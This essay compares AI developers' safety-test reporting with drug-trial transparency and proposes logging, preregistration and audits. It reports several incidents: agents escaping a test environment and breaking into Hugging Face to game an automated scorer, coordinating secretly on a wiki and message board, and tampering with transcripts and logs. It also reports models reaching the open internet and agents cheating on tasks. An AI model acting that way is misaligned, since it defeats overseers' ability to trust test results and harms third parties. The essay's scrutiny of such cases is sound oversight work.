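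AI developers run, select and summarise most of their own tests. As far as outsiders can tell, no government rechecks their raw data the way the FDA rechecks data from drug trials.

AI developers' interests are more mixed than drug companies', though. A high score on a hacking test shows that a model may be dangerous, but the developer can also use it to promote the model's skill, whereas no drug company gains by reporting more heart attacks. Developers have also disclosed embarrassing results without a court order. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which its Claude models had reached the open internet, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026).

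There is now some direct evidence for the conclusion, in addition to the analogy. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, when AI agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarised OpenAI's first account as a theft of solutions to the test. OpenAI then gave about 1,300 transcripts to METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports their finding that the agents could already produce an answer to any task without solving it properly, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to get the automated scorer to accept those answers as legitimate.

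Reviewers used the transcripts to correct the explanation of a serious incident, as the case report forms were used to correct the explanations for withdrawals from Study 329. This is one case, and reviewers chose it because something had plainly gone wrong. No incident prompted METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report. METR found a wrong answer about training but still agreed with the report's main conclusion.

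### The four defects in AI testing

Each kind of distortion in the drug cases has a plausible counterpart in AI testing.

| Defect | Drug example | AI counterpart | Record that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing trials | Reboxetine's unpublished trials | Test runs or model variants that the developer doesn't report | A log of every run |
| Missing or changed outcomes | Outcomes added to Study 329 | Scoring that changes once the results are in | A dated test plan |
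| Weak ascertainment | Pneumonia without an X-ray in the Tamiflu trials | Tests too weak to bring out the ability or behaviour | Test settings and transcripts |
| Reclassified events | Suicidal behaviour coded as "emotional lability" | Incidents recorded under milder terms | Transcripts and the first incident notes |

### Variants that nobody reports

The best-documented example comes from a popularity ranking, not a safety test. On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site calculates scores from the votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the site let some developers test many variants of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, ten from Google between January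 and March, and none from academic laboratories.

Each score includes some random error because a limited number of people vote. The variant with the highest score probably got there partly by luck, so its score tends to overstate its quality. To measure this error, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

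Both scores had 95% intervals of roughly 21 points either side, which implies a standard error of about 11. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high on average. Meta's variants presumably weren't identical, and trying many versions and releasing the best one is ordinary product development, so only the part of the score that comes from luck is misleading. However, the site didn't guarantee that the version on its leaderboard was the one the public could use.

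The size of the advantage in practice is uncertain. Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private variants, and their article gives the simulated gain as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The article discloses that eight of its 13 authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

In a test of a dangerous ability, a developer with the same freedom would select the lowest score rather than the highest, because a low score makes its model look safer. Suppose a developer wants to know how often its model can break into a simulated company network. The developer tries eight setups, with different instructions, tools and time limits, and runs 100 tasks in each.

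| Setup | Successes in 100 tasks |
|---|---|
| A (published) | 4 |
| B | 9 |
| C | 10 |
| D | 11 |
| E | 12 |
| F | 13 |
| G | 14 |
| H | 15 |

The system card reports setup A and its success rate of 4%. The other seven setups average 12 successes per 100 tasks, so the full record has 4 + 84 = 88 successes in 800 tasks, or 11%. A confidence interval calculated from setup A alone would still mislead readers. It runs from about 1.6% to 9.8%, which excludes 11%, because the calculation assumes that nobody chose setup A for its result.

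Setup A may be a sound test. If the true rate were 11% in every setup, at least one of the eight would produce four or fewer successes about 9% of the time. Chance alone would often produce as much variation as the eight results show (p is about 0.3). The developer could therefore run eight sound tests, falsify nothing and still mislead readers by choosing which one to publish.

If the developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that succeeds at least 10% of the time, the published figure would put this model clearly below that threshold. The interval for the full record is about 9.0% to 13.4%, which neither supports nor refutes the claim that the model is below 10%. The average may also be the wrong figure to use, because a criminal can look for the setup that works best, whereas a doctor wants to know how a drug works on average. If setup H really is better than the others, its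 15% success rate matters more than the 11% average. The developer would need to repeat the test of setup H to find out whether it is better.

No public evidence appears to show a developer doing this with a safety test. The nearest documented case is an incident that a developer did not report. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) says that OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks before acknowledging, in September 2026, that its agents had used a German wiki to coordinate with each other. Outside researchers had published the story first. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that visitors from OpenAI's internet addresses had viewed the wiki just before the activity stopped, and concluded partly from this that the company had known about the activity before the Hugging Face attack.

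That evidence of exactly when OpenAI knew is circumstantial. But the company had asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so reviewers with extensive access to one week of transcripts had no reason to come across the wiki. IQWiG had the same problem with reboxetine until it learned which trials existed. Forlini (2026) reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that OpenAI has since published six more incidents under a new disclosure framework. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the EU code OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting some incidents, but not this kind.

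### Scoring that changes the answer

Suppose a model refuses to explain how to make a poison, then explains it when the user asks again. A grader who reads only the first answer will mark the model safe, and one who reads the whole conversation will mark it unsafe. If the developer chooses between those rules after seeing the totals, it is doing what Study 329 did in relying on outcomes that were not in the protocol.

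*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested how much such choices matter. It examined whether scaffolds, the software around a model that lets it use tools or work in several steps, make models less safe. It found that the choice of scoring method could create an apparent effect on safety or reverse it. The researchers registered 29 analysis choices in advance, which they describe as almost unheard of in AI safety evaluation. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) adds other choices that researchers can adjust until they like the answer, including the model, the wording of the instructions and the settings for how random its output is.

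These studies show what a change of scoring could do, but there seems to be no public case of a developer changing the scoring after seeing the results of a safety test. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because developers rarely publish a dated plan for a test, so outsiders usually have nothing to compare the system card with.

### Tests that are too weak

A test can miss a dangerous ability if the model has too little time, poor tools or unhelpful instructions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) cites an article by Steven Adler, who argues that companies should run safety tests on the most capable versions of their models. Even if the developer reports it honestly, a low score from a weaker version establishes little, like a count of pneumonia in a trial that took no X-rays.

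The Hugging Face incident shows how much test conditions can matter. OpenAI found that its agents misbehaved most when they had a task that might be impossible and a large allowance of time and computation for reasoning, sometimes far larger than customers get. According to Forlini, the hardest 22% of the tasks accounted for 93% of those that agents discussed on an improvised message board. A test with easier tasks and a normal allowance would probably have shown much less misbehaviour, and readers of the results could not have known that the agents misbehaved more under other conditions.

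OpenAI's monitoring was weak too. About 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages on the board, and 700 of the agents took part in the attack, but the company didn't learn that its own agents were responsible until about a week after the attack peaked. If OpenAI had published a count of serious incidents on 15 July, it would have unintentionally left this one out.

### What to call an incident

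OpenAI and Hugging Face first presented what had happened as a partnership to address a "security incident", according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. OpenAI later wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had at first understood the attack "primarily as a security issue" and had since concluded that the models were resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

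This case resembles Study 329 much less than it may seem to. The agents had broken into a company's systems, so "security incident" was accurate, whereas "emotional lability" in Study 329 hid what the investigators had written. OpenAI itself also changed the description within weeks. Still, the label can affect a count of such cases, because a reader looking for models that pursued aims their developers did not intend would not search a list of security breaches.

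Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to the newer terms instead. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, they argue that words such as "rogue" and "misaligned" direct investigators towards the model's behaviour and away from the managers who designed the test and its surroundings. Both complaints can be right, since one incident can involve a security failure, a misaligned model and a bad management decision. An AI incident log could keep the relevant part of the transcript next to the category, much as drug trial listings keep the doctor's own words.

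### Where AI differs from drugs

Outsiders can test a released AI model themselves with only access to it and some computing power, whereas rerunning a drug trial can take years and thousands of patients. The security company Gray Swan routinely tests new models, and by early December 2026 its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had reports on 78 models and 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from the same family, in 18.6%.

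Outside testing is a substantial advantage over the drug cases. If the developer in the invented example publishes 4% and three outside groups find about 11%, readers will know that something is wrong without seeing any internal file. Outside testing also reduces the incentive to report only favourable results, because other groups may soon contradict them.

But outside testing covers only what the public can use. A research model that OpenAI had not released led the Hugging Face attack, so no outside tester could have given a warning. Released models usually come with safeguards, so outsiders measure the model and its safeguards together and may not learn what the model could do without them. Outsiders also can't see what the model did inside the company. Gray Swan sensibly keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but readers then have to trust its account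 of its own tests, including its statement that it publishes every result.

An AI developer's own evidence is harder to check than a drug company's because AI developers have no standard report. Readers can spot a gap in a clinical study report because the E3 guideline prescribes its contents. System cards have no agreed contents, so a reader can't tell whether a developer left out a test or never ran it.

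AI safety claims are also often vague. In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, writes that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. It is hard to say what finding would contradict "the risk is low", whereas a specific claim like "Tamiflu reduces pneumonia" can turn out to be false. Outsiders with full access to AI records are therefore likely to find conclusions unsupported more often than they reverse them.

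AI records have a further weakness: the model being tested may be able to alter them, whereas patients in drug trials do not edit their case report forms. The agents in the Hugging Face incident modified transcripts of their earlier activities and tampered with logs to get past the scorer. Reviewers who treat a transcript as the rawest record need either to know that the model could not write to it or to have a separate log to compare it with.

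Speed also matters more for AI models than for drugs. Roche released the full Tamiflu reports about four years after Jefferson first asked for them, and the drug was still on sale. Developers replace AI models within months, so a reanalysis that took four years would usually concern a model that few people still used, though it might expose a flaw in a test the developer still used on newer models. METR and Redwood published their 91-page analysis about six weeks after the attack, which shows that outsiders can work fast enough when a company hands over the records.

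Finally, publishing AI safety records carries different risks from publishing drug dossiers. The main danger with the dossiers was to patients' privacy, and companies could black out names. Transcripts of a biological weapons test might contain instructions that help someone build a weapon, and removing those could remove the evidence a reviewer needs. Publishing test questions can also spoil the test, since models may be trained on them, whereas publishing a trial protocol doesn't affect the patients. These risks are good reasons to show some records only to vetted reviewers, but they give little reason to withhold the number of runs, the scores from each setup or the date of the test plan.

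### Proposals for registration, standards and audits

Several proposals would apply some of the clinical trial system's general rules to AI, but none seems to draw on the Tamiflu case.

*Reproducibility* (2025) proposes that AI conferences and journals require preregistration, in which researchers publish their predictions and planned experiments before running them. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* also suggests that conferences, journals and funders encourage it. Medical journals could impose rules on drug companies because the companies wanted their trials published there. AI developers publish system cards on their own websites, so a journal's rule would not cover those, and a regulator or a large customer would probably have to impose one.

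Registration would also be easier to evade than it is for drug trials. A large drug trial is slow and hard to hide, but a developer could try eight setups informally and then register the one it liked. In the invented example, registration would help only if the developer's systems automatically logged every run and an outsider could inspect the log.

Reporting standards are a more modest step. *STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out what a developer should report about its tests of chemical and biological risks, and it cites CONSORT, the checklist that medical journals use for reports of randomised trials. Such a standard would make gaps visible, but it can't show whether the developer reported truthfully.

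Audits could check that. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes outside assessment of safety and security practices at leading companies, and cites the medical journal editors' statement on trial registration. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for the US government, would place independent examiners inside AI companies, as regulators do at large banks and nuclear plants. An examiner on site could see runs that a company never wrote up, which someone reading a dossier could not. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that companies systematically log incidents in which agents violate their developers' intentions, and investigate the worst ones in depth. Drug companies record adverse events in a similar way.

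Some of the objections come from people who favour more scrutiny. Cotra thinks talk of auditing and verification puts "the cart before the horse", because no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Developers report scores on alignment tests, but nobody can easily tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests. She would rather see companies and outside investigators publish much more of their evidence, so that competitors can copy safety methods that work and other scientists can judge the investigators as well as the companies. Her own team described its methods in an appendix but did not release its prompts or code.

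Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports many questions about the science and the evaluators' independence. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight. Preregistration also has drawbacks. According to *Reproducibility*, it can make projects longer and more stressful, although researchers who have used it generally recommend it.

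Cotra's objection is a good argument against certifying a model as safe, because an auditor can't certify compliance with a standard that doesn't exist. It is much weaker against registering and logging tests. IQWiG didn't need a theory of depression to ask Pfizer for a list of its trials. Outsiders can likewise ask a developer how many test setups it tried, even if the science of AI risk is unsettled.
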